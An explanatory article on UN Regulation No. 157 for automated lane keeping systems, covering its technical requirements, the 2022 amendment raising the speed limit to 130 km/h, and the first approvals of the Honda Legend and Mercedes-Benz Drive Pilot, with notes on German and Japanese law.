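# UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping: the 2022 amendment and the first approvals, from the Honda Legend to Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

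## What does UN Regulation No. 157 approve, and what must the car do?

UN Regulation No. 157 is an international technical rule for Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS), which drive a car on motorways while the person at the wheel attends to something else. Once the driver switches the system on, it steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without further input. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted the regulation in June 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. Highways News reported it as the first binding international regulation for Level 3 automation. The original version covered only passenger cars and speeds up to 60 km/h, so in practice it applied to traffic jams and slow motorway queues. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. In June 2026, the same forum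 adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Level 3 and Level 2

The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering association, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, summarizes this as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions and the person may look away, but they must remain available and take over when the system asks.

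Level 2 and Level 3 systems can look identical from outside, since both hold the lane and keep a gap to the car in front, but they differ in who has to notice trouble. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), the UN's separate rule for Level 2 systems, states that only systems of Level 3 and above may permit the driver to disengage from driving, because only they can manage every situation reasonably expected within their operating conditions. A Level 2 driver must be ready to take over without notice. Much of Regulation No. 157 concerns how long a Level 3 driver's notice lasts and what the car does if nobody responds.

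### Type approval and mutual recognition

The regulation works through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle model or system meets a technical regulation, so nobody has to test each car. The legal basis is a 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations. The United Nations (2016) published the current text, which is the agreement's third revision. The approval authority of one contracting party (a state or the EU, once it has joined the agreement) carries out the required checks and declares that the type conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that every car it sells is identical to the approved one.

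To have an ALKS approved, the manufacturer submits a sample vehicle and documents on the system's design. A technical service, a testing organisation that acts for the authority, runs the prescribed tests, and the authority uses audits and spot checks to assess whether the manufacturer's safety case is strong enough. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the manufacturer, which must show, for instance, that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum over the system's lifetime. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), the manufacturer also remains responsible for safety over that lifetime after approval.

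The certificate is valuable because approvals are mutually recognised. Every other party that applies the regulation must accept the approval for its own market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". However, if a party finds that approved cars do not conform to the technical requirements, it notifies the authority that issued the approval and may ban the cars' sale and use until the fault is fixed. The issuing authority must withdraw the approval if the manufacturer has not fixed the fault within three months, which the authority can normally extend once by up to three more.

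Forty-three parties were present for the adoption vote. GlobalAutoRegs records 42 votes in favour and one abstention. The United Nations treaty record gives the adoption date as 24 June 2020 and now lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the EU. Fifty-four did so from the first day, and Uganda, the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan came later. The United States and China are not on the list. A new regulation takes effect for every party that does not object or opt out, so a country can be on the list without having taken any view on whether its own drivers may look away from the road.

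### Approval is not permission

An approval certifies the technology, but national traffic law determines whether a driver may use it. The introduction to the regulation leaves each country's rules on driver behaviour unchanged.

German law permitted Level 3 driving more than three years before any UN regulation existed under which a manufacturer could have a lane keeping system approved. In a 2018 paper, the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, noted that Level 3 driving had until recently been considered unlawful, or at least legally problematic, because it lets the driver turn to other things. New sections of the Road Traffic Act removed the doubt on 21 June 2017. The automated function still needs its own approval in addition to the car's ordinary registration, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) explains. Under section 1a of the Act,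 as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, whoever activates the function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even with no hands on the wheel.

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 April 2020, also ahead of the UN rule. The Japanese police explain its effects in *Police Efforts toward Realization of Automated Driving*, slides for SIP-adus, the government's research programme on automated driving. A driver who uses the automated driving device properly may talk on a hand-held phone or watch a screen, which other drivers may not do. Drunk driving stays illegal, and the driver must remain able to take over at once. According to the police, the driver is also responsible for obeying signals and speed limits, and meets this duty by using the device correctly. Driving with a deficient data recorder is punishable by up to three months in prison or a fine of up to 50,000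 yen.

Arrangements differ elsewhere. In Britain, for example, the Vehicle Certification Agency has a separate listing for self-driving vehicles. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country in which it drives, and an annex to the UN certificate has a table in which the manufacturer declares the countries where it has had the system assessed against local rules. A certificate from one authority can therefore allow the car to be sold in many countries without making its Level 3 function usable in all of them.

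### Switching on, and staying available

The system may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and that have a physical barrier or other separation, by design, between opposing directions of traffic. This takes away two of the hardest problems in driving, people on foot and oncoming cars, at least in normal conditions. The system is off at each new start of the car and becomes active only on a deliberate action by the driver. Several other conditions must hold at that moment:

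- the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over;
- the system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safe operation;
- the data recorder is working;
- the weather and the road are within the system's limits.

If any of these lapses later, the system must as a rule ask the driver to take back control.

Once the system is active, the car stays in its lane and keeps a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. This gap grows with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, at 60 km/h. The forward detection range, the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise another road user, must be at least 46 m. A car braking from 60 km/h at 5 m/s², the threshold above which the regulation classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre, stops in about 28 m. That leaves 18 m, or roughly 1.1 seconds, for the system to recognise an obstacle and react.

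A driver who is allowed to look away from the road could also fall asleep or climb into the back seat, so the car has to monitor the driver. It must issue a request to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation lists blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movements and use of the car's controls as examples, but the manufacturer chooses the signs and has to justify the choice. As soon as the system judges the driver unavailable, it must give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a request to take over.

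### The handover

The regulation calls that request a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a sudden downpour, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The demand consists of a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. At the same moment, the car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving, but the driver's phone is unaffected.

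If the driver does nothing, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop. At a steady 60 km/h (16.67 m/s) the sequence runs as follows.

| Time since the demand began | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Signals the driver to take over | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, with vibration | 67 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the stop and turns on the hazard lights | 167 m |
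| About 14 s | Reaches a standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | About 201 m |

The last stretch is the braking distance, v²/(2a) = 16.67²/(2 × 4), or about 35 m. The system must aim to keep deceleration to no more than 4 m/s², except for very short jolts to rouse the driver or in a severe failure. In a severe failure, the system may also begin the stop immediately. The 10 seconds are a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum.

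The car covers 167 m before the stop begins, more than three times the minimum detection range, so when it first issues the demand it cannot confirm that the road it will cover during the wait is clear. It must therefore keep driving properly while it waits, including braking and avoiding collisions. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign of availability, 30 seconds can pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand and 10 more before braking begins, so the car comes to rest after about a minute and some 950 m. That seems tolerable at jam speeds with the system still in control, but the distance would be much longer at motorway speeds.

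During a transition demand, taking hold of the steering wheel ends automated driving only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing the brake with no hand on the wheel may slow the car and triggers a transition demand, but it does not switch the system off. After a handover, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or holding speed, because that would leave the driver unsure how much of the driving they had to do.

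In the original version, the car performs the minimum risk manoeuvre within its lane. It stops in a live traffic lane with its hazard lights flashing and will not move off without manual input. The system then stays unavailable until the next engine start. A car stopped there is still at risk, though less so than a moving car that nobody is driving.

### The record of who was driving

Each car must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, because after a crash the driver and the manufacturer may each have reason to claim that the other was in control. It logs every activation and deactivation, every transition demand and its cause, every emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre, severe failures, detected collisions, and any time the system reduced or suppressed the driver's input. Each entry includes the date, the time to within one second, and a link to the software version in use.

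At 60 km/h a car travels 17 m in one second, and a takeover and a collision can easily both happen in that time. The regulation therefore requires that entries with the same timestamp still show their order. The data must survive a severe crash and resist tampering, while national law determines who may read them. The minimum requirement is a log of events that can establish who was in control, but it need not include the car's speed or what its sensors detected.

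### Cut-ins, and what the system need not avoid

In dense traffic the likeliest trouble is a slower car that pushes in from the next lane. The regulation defines by formula when the system must avoid hitting it. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between the two cars divided by the difference in their speeds, taken at the moment when the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if

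TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The first term is the time to collision that corresponds to the distance needed to shed the difference at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 s works as an allowance for delay before the brakes bite.

If an ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and another vehicle cuts in at 40 km/h, the speed difference is 5.56 m/s. The threshold is then 5.56/12 + 0.35, or about 0.81 s, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 m. The system is required to avoid a crash if the other vehicle cuts in 5 m ahead, but not if it cuts in 4 m ahead. If the other vehicle is travelling at only 20 km/h, the necessary gap grows to about 14 m, because the braking part of the distance rises with the square of the speed difference.

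The duty applies only if the vehicle cutting in also holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The formula therefore does not cover a driver who cuts in and brakes. The system must cope even with full braking by a leading car, unless that car had just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance.

Outside these limits, the regulation does not require the system to avoid every collision, but the system must still brake as hard as necessary and limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. It must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy because a crash has become likely.

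## What did the 2022 amendment change?

Work on a higher speed limit began before the original regulation had taken effect. In September 2020 Germany put two proposals to GRVA, the working party that drafts WP.29's rules on automated vehicles. One would raise the limit from 60 to 130 km/h and the other would allow lane changes. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, eleven delegations were "rather supportive", among them China, France, Britain, South Korea and the European Commission. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h.

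Japan, Canada and the United States supported neither proposal. They cited the framework document setting WP.29's priorities for automated driving, so their recorded reservation concerned the order of work more than the danger of driving at 130 km/h. By February 2021 Japan backed the work, though it called the timetable ambitious. The American expert wanted to separate "convenience" lane changes from higher speeds and emergency lane changes, and to leave the convenience changes to the group writing general requirements for automated vehicles. Of the three countries, only Japan applies Regulation No. 157. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that all three endorsed the general rule on automated driving that WP.29 adopted in June 2026.

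GRVA settled the text in May 2022, and WP.29 adopted it in June as the 01 series of amendments. The amendments entered into force on 4 January 2023.

### Which vehicles it covers

A separate amendment extended the regulation to trucks and buses. OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed it in September 2020. According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA put the text forward for a WP.29 vote in November 2021. GlobalAutoRegs lists 22 June 2022 as the date it took effect. Heavy vehicles must keep a longer gap than cars, such as 40 m instead of 26.7 m at 60 km/h.

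Accounts differ on whether the 130 km/h limit also applies to heavy vehicles. Werner, in *UN Regulation extends automated driving up to 130 km/h*, reproduced the UN press release, which described the higher limit as one for "passenger cars and light duty vehicles". The International Road Transport Union (IRU), in *New automated driving speed limit paves the way for heavy-duty vehicles* (2022), likewise understood that rules for heavy vehicles would follow later.

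The UN legal text is broader. It covers categories M and N, which run from cars to coaches and from vans to heavy trucks, and its speed clause allows 130 km/h for all of them. (The "1" after the N in the scope clause is a footnote mark, not a reference to category N1, which means vans.) The restriction to cars and vans appears only in a footnote on regular lane changes, which are those made in normal driving, such as overtaking. On that wording, a manufacturer could have had a truck approved to drive itself at 80 km/h, but not to overtake.

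### Conditions for driving above 60 km/h

To get approval for speeds above 60 km/h, a manufacturer must show that the car's sensors can detect obstacles far enough ahead. The regulation sets minimum detection ranges, assuming that the car brakes at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance, v²/(2 × 5 m/s²), from each minimum gives the distance, and therefore the time, left to recognise an obstacle and start braking.

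| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance | Remaining distance | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 18 m | 1.09 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 38 m | 12 m | 0.63 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 11 m | 0.48 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 63 m | 13 m | 0.50 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 13 m | 0.46 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93 m | 17 m | 0.54 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111 m | 19 m | 0.57 s |
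| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 20 m | 0.54 s |

The time to react roughly halves between 60 and 80 km/h and then stays near half a second. Only the system has to react in that time, which would be very short for a person. The system may also brake harder than 5 m/s² in an emergency. At 8 m/s², which is achievable on dry asphalt, it would stop from 130 km/h in about 82 m. Manufacturers interpolate for speeds between the rows of the table, so the 95 km/h version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot needs a detection range of at least 82.5 m.

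Rain and ice reduce grip, which removes this reserve. During the negotiations, the French expert objected that the drafting group had not discussed tyres, whose grip changes when owners replace them or fit winter ones. The regulation deals with grip in general terms, by requiring the system to lower its maximum speed to suit the actual detection range and the braking that the road allows. For example, if a wet road permits braking at only 3 m/s², a car with a detection range of 150 m and a reaction time of 0.54 s should drive no faster than about 102 km/h.

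The second condition concerns where the car stops if the driver does not respond to a transition demand. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, because a stationary car in a fast lane is a serious hazard. The system has to choose the stopping place that carries the least risk, such as a hard shoulder. It normally waits at least three seconds into the manoeuvre before starting to change lanes, and it uses the indicator instead of the hazard lights during the lane change. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking. It may also stop in its own lane if moving over would be more dangerous. The ability to overtake remains optional, so a system can have approval for 130 km/h and never leave its lane in normal driving.

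The driver still gets at least ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in that time, more than twice the minimum detection range. If the driver falls asleep just after last showing a sign of being available, a car at 130 km/h could travel about 2.1 km before stopping, compared with about 950 m at 60 km/h.

### Where the demands loosen

Some duties become weaker above 60 km/h. Up to that speed, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h and is close to the middle of the car's path. At higher speeds it need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". Pedestrians are banned from these roads, but people leave their cars after a breakdown or a crash. The system must still be able to stop for somebody standing in the lane at every speed it operates at, so the weaker duty concerns people who walk into the car's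 path. The sensors may detect them too late for the car to stop.

The table of following distances also ends at 60 km/h. Above that, the car must keep the minimum distance set by the country it is driving in, so the required gap can change at a border. The system must still avoid hitting a leading car that brakes fully, and the formula for vehicles that cut in still applies. If a truck at 80 km/h pulls out in front of a car at 130 km/h, the speed difference is 13.9 m/s and the threshold is 13.9/12 + 0.35, or about 1.5 s, so the system must avoid the collision if the truck enters more than about 21 m ahead.

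The amendment also added manoeuvres that the original version did not allow. A suitably equipped car may move aside to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, steer partly into the next lane to pass an obstacle, or swerve across a lane marking to avoid a crash. It may swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking and does not force a car in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

### A regular lane change

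Before it may overtake, the car needs sensors that cover at least 9 m to each side of its centreline, both ahead and behind. It must have a reason to move, such as a slower vehicle in front, and enough free space must be available or about to appear. The system should not start the procedure if it knows that it will have to issue a transition demand on the way. The change then proceeds in this order:

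1. The system switches on the indicator and suspends lane keeping.
2. The car drifts towards the lane marking. National traffic rules determine how long it must indicate before it crosses.
3. The manoeuvre proper begins when the front tyre crosses the marking. The system aims to keep sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² beyond what the bend itself produces.
4. The manoeuvre ends when the rear wheels have crossed. Lane keeping resumes and the indicator goes off.

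The system must also check for vehicles that might enter the same space from the far side. If it cannot detect whether such a vehicle is indicating, it must generally wait unless the vehicle's movement shows that the paths will not conflict.

When changing lanes ahead of a faster car, the system should aim not to make that car brake. If traffic makes braking unavoidable, the other car must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance that the automated car travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the other driver begins to brake 0.4 s after the automated car's front tyre crosses the marking, provided the automated car first drifted sideways for at least one second while its sensors saw the full width of the approaching car. Otherwise the assumed delay is 1.4 s, presumably because the other driver did not get that second of warning.

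These limits give a minimum gap at the moment of crossing:

s = (v_rear − v_car) × t + (v_rear − v_car)² / (2 × 3 m/s²) + v_car × 1 s

where t is the delay. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), which examined Level 2 lane changes in live traffic, gives a formula of the same form for UN Regulation No. 171. Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and another approaches at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s). With the short delay the gap must be 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8, or about 43 m. With the long one it must be 51 m.

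The limits are looser during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car behind may have to brake at 3.7 m/s², and half a second's distance is enough if the automated car is moving to a slower lane or the hard shoulder. In the same example, with the short delay, the required gap shrinks to 27 m. This adds some risk for the car behind, but it helps get an unattended car out of fast traffic.

### Unseen cars and roads without a speed limit

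When the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that a car is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. This assumption has much the same effect as a minimum rearward sensor range, though the regulation does not set one in metres. To change lanes at 100 km/h ahead of an unseen car doing 160 km/h, the automated car needs 81 m clear behind it. At 80 km/h it needs 113 m, so the sensors must reach further back when the car is travelling more slowly.

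The assumption is reasonable where a speed limit applies and most drivers roughly keep to it. But on a German motorway without a limit, a car can lawfully approach at 200 km/h. If that car is 81 m back when the automated car pulls out at 100 km/h, the approaching driver would have to brake at about 9 m/s², three times what the regulation allows, to preserve the one-second gap. Avoiding a collision would take about 5.5 m/s². A system can therefore satisfy the calculation and still pull out into the path of a driver who is obeying the law.

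Germany itself proposed a remedy in November 2024, when GRVA was reviewing the footnote on lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would allow regular lane changes only on roads where the system can "assess and handle" the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind. Heavy trucks and coaches could change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for every class of vehicle, which suggests that the proposal would lift the earlier ban on their regular lane changes. Japan and the industry associations asked for changes to the text. WP.29 adopted a simplified version in June 2025 as Supplement 4 to the 01 series, with all 37 parties present in favour, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new rule addresses the objection, but "assess and handle" leaves the approval authority to judge how far behind it a car must be able to see.

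The 2022 amendment requires tests with a motorcycle target as well as a car. FEMA, the federation of European motorcyclists' associations, had complained since 2016 that manufacturers did not seem to test driver assistance with motorcycles in mind. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW then found that cars could detect motorcycles, but that adaptive cruise control responded poorly to riders near the edge of the lane. In many of its tests, the driver had to step in to prevent a collision. In FEMA's *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), general secretary Dolf Willigers welcomed the motorcycle tests, but said that the federation would watch for manufacturers taking "short cuts" in testing, and that motorcycle safety must have the highest priority in fast lane changes.

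### The careful driver as a benchmark

Where its formulas do not apply, the regulation measures the system against a "competent and careful human driver". An alternative is a target accident rate, which the EU adopted in Regulation 2022/1426. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that it is difficult to prove that a system meets such a target in all the conditions it is designed for. A simulated driver is easier to use. Engineers run the simulated driver through a dangerous scenario, and if it avoids the crash, the automated car should too.

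Annex 3 of the regulation contains such models as guidance, not as a binding test. One, from Japan, is based on a reaction time. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, adjusts its braking to how dangerous the gap has become. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the second model's settings: a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s², and a limit of 12.65 m/s³ on how quickly braking can increase. With these settings, a driver braking as hard as the model allows would need about 144 m to stop from 130 km/h, just within the 150 m detection range the regulation requires at that speed.

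The model's first condition for braking for a cut-in is that the other vehicle is ahead and moving sideways towards the car. Many careful drivers would ease off earlier, for example when they see a truck closing on a slower one in the next lane. A system that only matched the model would not. The regulation separately requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, but does not quantify it.

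Researchers have also questioned how the regulation describes scenarios. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tested the driver models in cut-ins, cut-outs (in which the car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle) and sudden braking. The simulations used each scenario twice, once as recorded in real traffic and once reduced to a few parameters, as the regulation assumes. The models performed differently in the two versions, so whether a collision counts as preventable can depend partly on how an engineer has simplified the traffic.

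In simulations by Mattas and colleagues (2022), a scenario either ends in a collision or does not. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) criticizes this yes-or-no verdict and instead gives each scenario a probability of collision between 0 and 1. It calls a collision preventable if a skilled and attentive driver would avoid it with more than a chosen probability. This seems closer to how people drive, since even good drivers vary, but somebody has to choose the probability. Neither paper shows that the benchmark is too lenient overall, but they suggest that an authority should treat a pass in simulation as one piece of evidence among several.

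### How long the old approvals last

The amendment did not cancel approvals under the original version. Since 4 January 2023, no party that applies the regulation may refuse an approval because it follows the 01 series. Parties need not accept an approval under the original version if it was first issued after 1 September 2023, but they must accept earlier ones until 1 September 2027. So a system approved in 2021 for 60 km/h, without the longer detection range or the ability to pull over, keeps its guaranteed access to other countries' markets until then.

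## What did Japan approve in the Honda Legend, and Germany in Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot?

On 11 November 2020 Japan approved the Honda Legend, a large saloon, for Level 3 driving. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, called this the world's first such type approval in *世界初！ 自動運転車（レベル３）の型式指定を行いました* (2020). It granted the approval under Japanese law, about ten weeks before the UN regulation took effect. On 2 December 2021 the KBA, Germany's type-approval authority, granted the first approval under the UN regulation, for Drive Pilot in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class. The title of Hübner's report, *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system* (2021), is therefore right only if it refers to approval under the UN regulation.

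### Japan's own legal basis

Japan amended its Road Vehicle Act in May 2019, and the changes took effect on 1 April 2020. The amendment added Level 3 equipment to the list of vehicle equipment that must meet national safety standards (Honda, 2020). The ministry published the standard for this equipment on 31 March 2020, twelve weeks before WP.29 adopted the UN text. It was working to the government's target of having Level 3 cars on expressways by around 2020. The government's next target was Level 4 on expressways by around 2025, according to MLIT's *自動運転を巡る最近の動向* (2020).

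The two standards were nevertheless very similar. MLIT's *自動運行装置の国際基準の概要* notes that Japan held co-chair posts in the expert groups under WP.29 and promoted the UN rule, so it was helping to write that rule while preparing its own standard. The German government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) concluded that Japan's specifications essentially matched the UN criteria. Both standards require driver monitoring, a warning before the driver has to take over, and an automatic stop. Japan's standard requires the recorder to keep six months of data or 2,500 entries. Japan also asked manufacturers to put a sticker on the back of the car to show that it was automated.

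Honda applied for a type designation, the Japanese form of type approval. The National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory, a public testing body, checked the car against the standard. A Honda chief engineer later described the procedure to a government working group in *Honda LEGEND の トラフィックジャムパイロット における データ記録（DSSADおよびその他）の概要* (九鬼, 2024). It included tests of the actual vehicle, simulations, and an audit in which the manufacturer discloses information about development. Tests on public roads were optional. The procedure also covered the data recorder, software updates and cyber security, and Honda needed a separate certificate for how it manages cyber security as a company.

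The minister attaches operating conditions to each designation, and the system may work only within them. The approval therefore covered one system under one set of conditions. It had no automatic effect outside Japan, because the duty to recognise foreign approvals applies only to those granted under a UN regulation.

### What Traffic Jam Pilot could do

Honda named the system Traffic Jam Pilot, and its conditions kept it to that use. MLIT's *自動運行装置の概要* sets them out:

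- The car must be on an expressway or a connected motor road. Stretches without a central barrier, sharp bends, service areas and toll gates are excluded.
- The lane must be congested or nearly so, with vehicles in front and behind that are both driving near the middle of the lane.
- The car must be moving at less than about 30 km/h when the system starts, and at no more than about 50 km/h afterwards.
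- Heavy rain, snow, thick fog or low sun must not prevent the system from recognising the lane and the vehicles around it.
- The high-definition map and satellite positioning must be working, and the driver must be belted and sitting properly.

Because the two speeds differ, a driver in a queue moving steadily at 40 km/h could not start the system, but could keep using it if it was already on. Presumably Honda wanted to avoid repeated handovers in stop-and-go traffic. Honda explains that the system asks the driver to take over when the jam clears or the car reaches about 50 km/h. The margin below the UN limit of 60 km/h makes some difference to safety, since a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 19 m from 50 km/h, compared with 28 m from 60 km/h.

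Honda fitted the Legend with two cameras, five lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), one long-range radar and four medium-range radars. Another camera watches the driver. The car also has two batteries and two separate braking units, so that a single fault should not leave it unable to stop.

While the system drove, the driver could watch television or a DVD on the navigation screen, or search for a destination. According to Honda (2021), indicator lights around the cabin glow blue during Level 3 driving and flash orange when the driver has to take over. The lights matter because the car also has Level 2 functions, which let the driver take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road. Traffic Jam Pilot takes over from one of these functions, so the driver's duties can change while the car drives in much the same way.

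If the driver ignores the request, the alarm grows louder and the seat belt vibrates. The car then slows with its hazard lights and horn on, and changes lanes to reach the hard shoulder if it can. The Legend went further here than the original UN text, under which the car stopped in its own lane.

The Legend's records also go beyond the UN minimum. 九鬼 reports that the car stores its position with each event, and that it also stores movement data, such as acceleration and steering angle, when it makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also records video of its surroundings, at a resolution too low to read number plates. New video overwrites old, so investigators may not find any after a crash. The log omits the software version, but Honda can work it out from the car's update history.

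### A hundred leased cars

Honda began leasing the car on 5 March 2021, at a reference price of 11 million yen including tax. It planned to lease 100 cars and sold none outright. Only selected dealers offered the car, and servicing required a special certification from the ministry. Leasing presumably made it easier for Honda to keep track of the small fleet, though Honda gave no reason in its announcement.

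Before the launch, Honda had simulated about 10 million traffic situations and driven test cars about 1.3 million km on expressways. That is a lot of testing for 100 cars, but Honda did not publish how often test drivers had to intervene, so it is hard to judge from these figures how well the system performed. Honda stopped building the Legend around the end of 2021, and the approved model never became a mass-market car.

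### The KBA's approval of Drive Pilot

The KBA and Mercedes-Benz announced the German approval on 9 December 2021, a week after the KBA granted it. The authority's president, Richard Damm, said it had applied a "strict standard". According to Hübner, the KBA first had to adapt its procedures to two other new UN regulations, No. 155 on cyber security and No. 156 on software updates, because approval under No. 157 requires compliance with both. The report of the announcement contains no test results or list of scenarios, so outsiders can tell which rules the KBA applied but not by what margin the car met them. More is known about who tested the later 95 km/h version. TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz erhält Genehmigung für hochautomatisiertes Fahren bis 95 km/h* (2024) names that company as the technical service.

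Drive Pilot uses the cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors of the car's ordinary driver assistance, plus several sensors that Mercedes-Benz considered indispensable for Level 3. Mercedes-Benz's *Conditionally automated driving* (2021) lists a lidar, a camera in the rear window, microphones, and a wetness sensor in the wheel well. The rear camera and the microphones are there mainly to detect the blue lights and sirens of emergency vehicles, which a driver watching a film may well miss.

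The car finds its exact position by matching satellite data with its sensor readings and a high-definition map. The map, which the car updates over a data connection, also includes roadworks and accidents. This can give the system far more warning than its sensors alone, since the regulation requires them to detect only what is within 46 m ahead at this speed. Steering, braking and the electrical supply each have a backup, so if one fails, the car can still manoeuvre while the driver takes over.

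Mercedes-Benz offered the system on 13,191 km of German motorway, in dense traffic and at up to 60 km/h. The driver switches it on with buttons in the steering wheel rim. It keeps its lane and its distance, and can brake or swerve within the lane if something unexpected happens. It also unlocks applications on the central display that are otherwise blocked while driving. The Japanese ministry published weather conditions for the Legend, but Mercedes-Benz's announcement gave no limits for rain or darkness. The wetness sensor suggests that a wet road affected when Drive Pilot could be used.

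Customers could order Drive Pilot from 17 May 2022. Automotive World's *Conditionally automated driving* gives the price before tax as 5,000 euros in the S-Class and 7,430 euros in the electric EQS, where buyers also had to take a driver assistance package for 2,430 euros. With German VAT at 19%, the S-Class price comes to 5,950 euros. Fortune (2024) described the European price as a three-year membership, while Mercedes-Benz's launch announcement called the system an optional extra.

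### What German law allows the driver to do

The 2017 amendment that permitted Level 3 driving in Germany followed a change to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which took effect for Germany in March 2016. Yet when the German government evaluated the law in April 2021, it knew of no manufacturer that had applied for a Level 3 approval. One reason was that Section 1a of the law requires the automated function either to comply with an international regulation that applies in Germany or to have an exemption under EU type-approval law. No such regulation was in force until January 2021, and nobody had used the exemption. The government also suspected that manufacturers needed a lot of time to develop the technology fully while the technical requirements were still under discussion. The KBA approved Drive Pilot less than eight months after that report.

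The driver's rights and duties are in section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, as set out in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003). The driver may turn away from the traffic and from the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. There are two situations in which they must do so without delay:

- the system asks them to; or
- they realise, or obvious circumstances should make them realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

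"Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case. The law does not set a limit in seconds. A driver who uses all of the UN regulation's ten seconds may therefore not have met the legal duty.

The second situation is harder to reconcile with the permission to look away. If thick fog closes in and the system fails to react, a driver who is reading may not notice at first, but the fog is arguably an obvious circumstance. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected to the bill in 2017 and asked for a thorough revision, partly because the bill shifted the remaining risks "to a high degree" onto the driver, according to the document published by the Bundestag. By May 2026 the act's wording had changed from "highly or fully automated" to "automated", but Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003) still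 contains the same duties.

### Who pays after a crash

German law makes other people liable before the manufacturer for a crash that happens while Drive Pilot is on, though a company is free to promise more than the law demands. Press reports, however, often claimed that Mercedes-Benz would be liable for any such crash. *Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot launched in Germany* (2022), for example, reported that the company would bear the legal responsibility instead of the driver, "in line with the requirements laid out by regulators".

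Under German law, according to the Bundestag's research service, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injury and damage from its operation even without being at fault. The only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a technical defect. The driver is also liable if at fault, and the law presumes fault unless the driver proves that they took proper care. Every car must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

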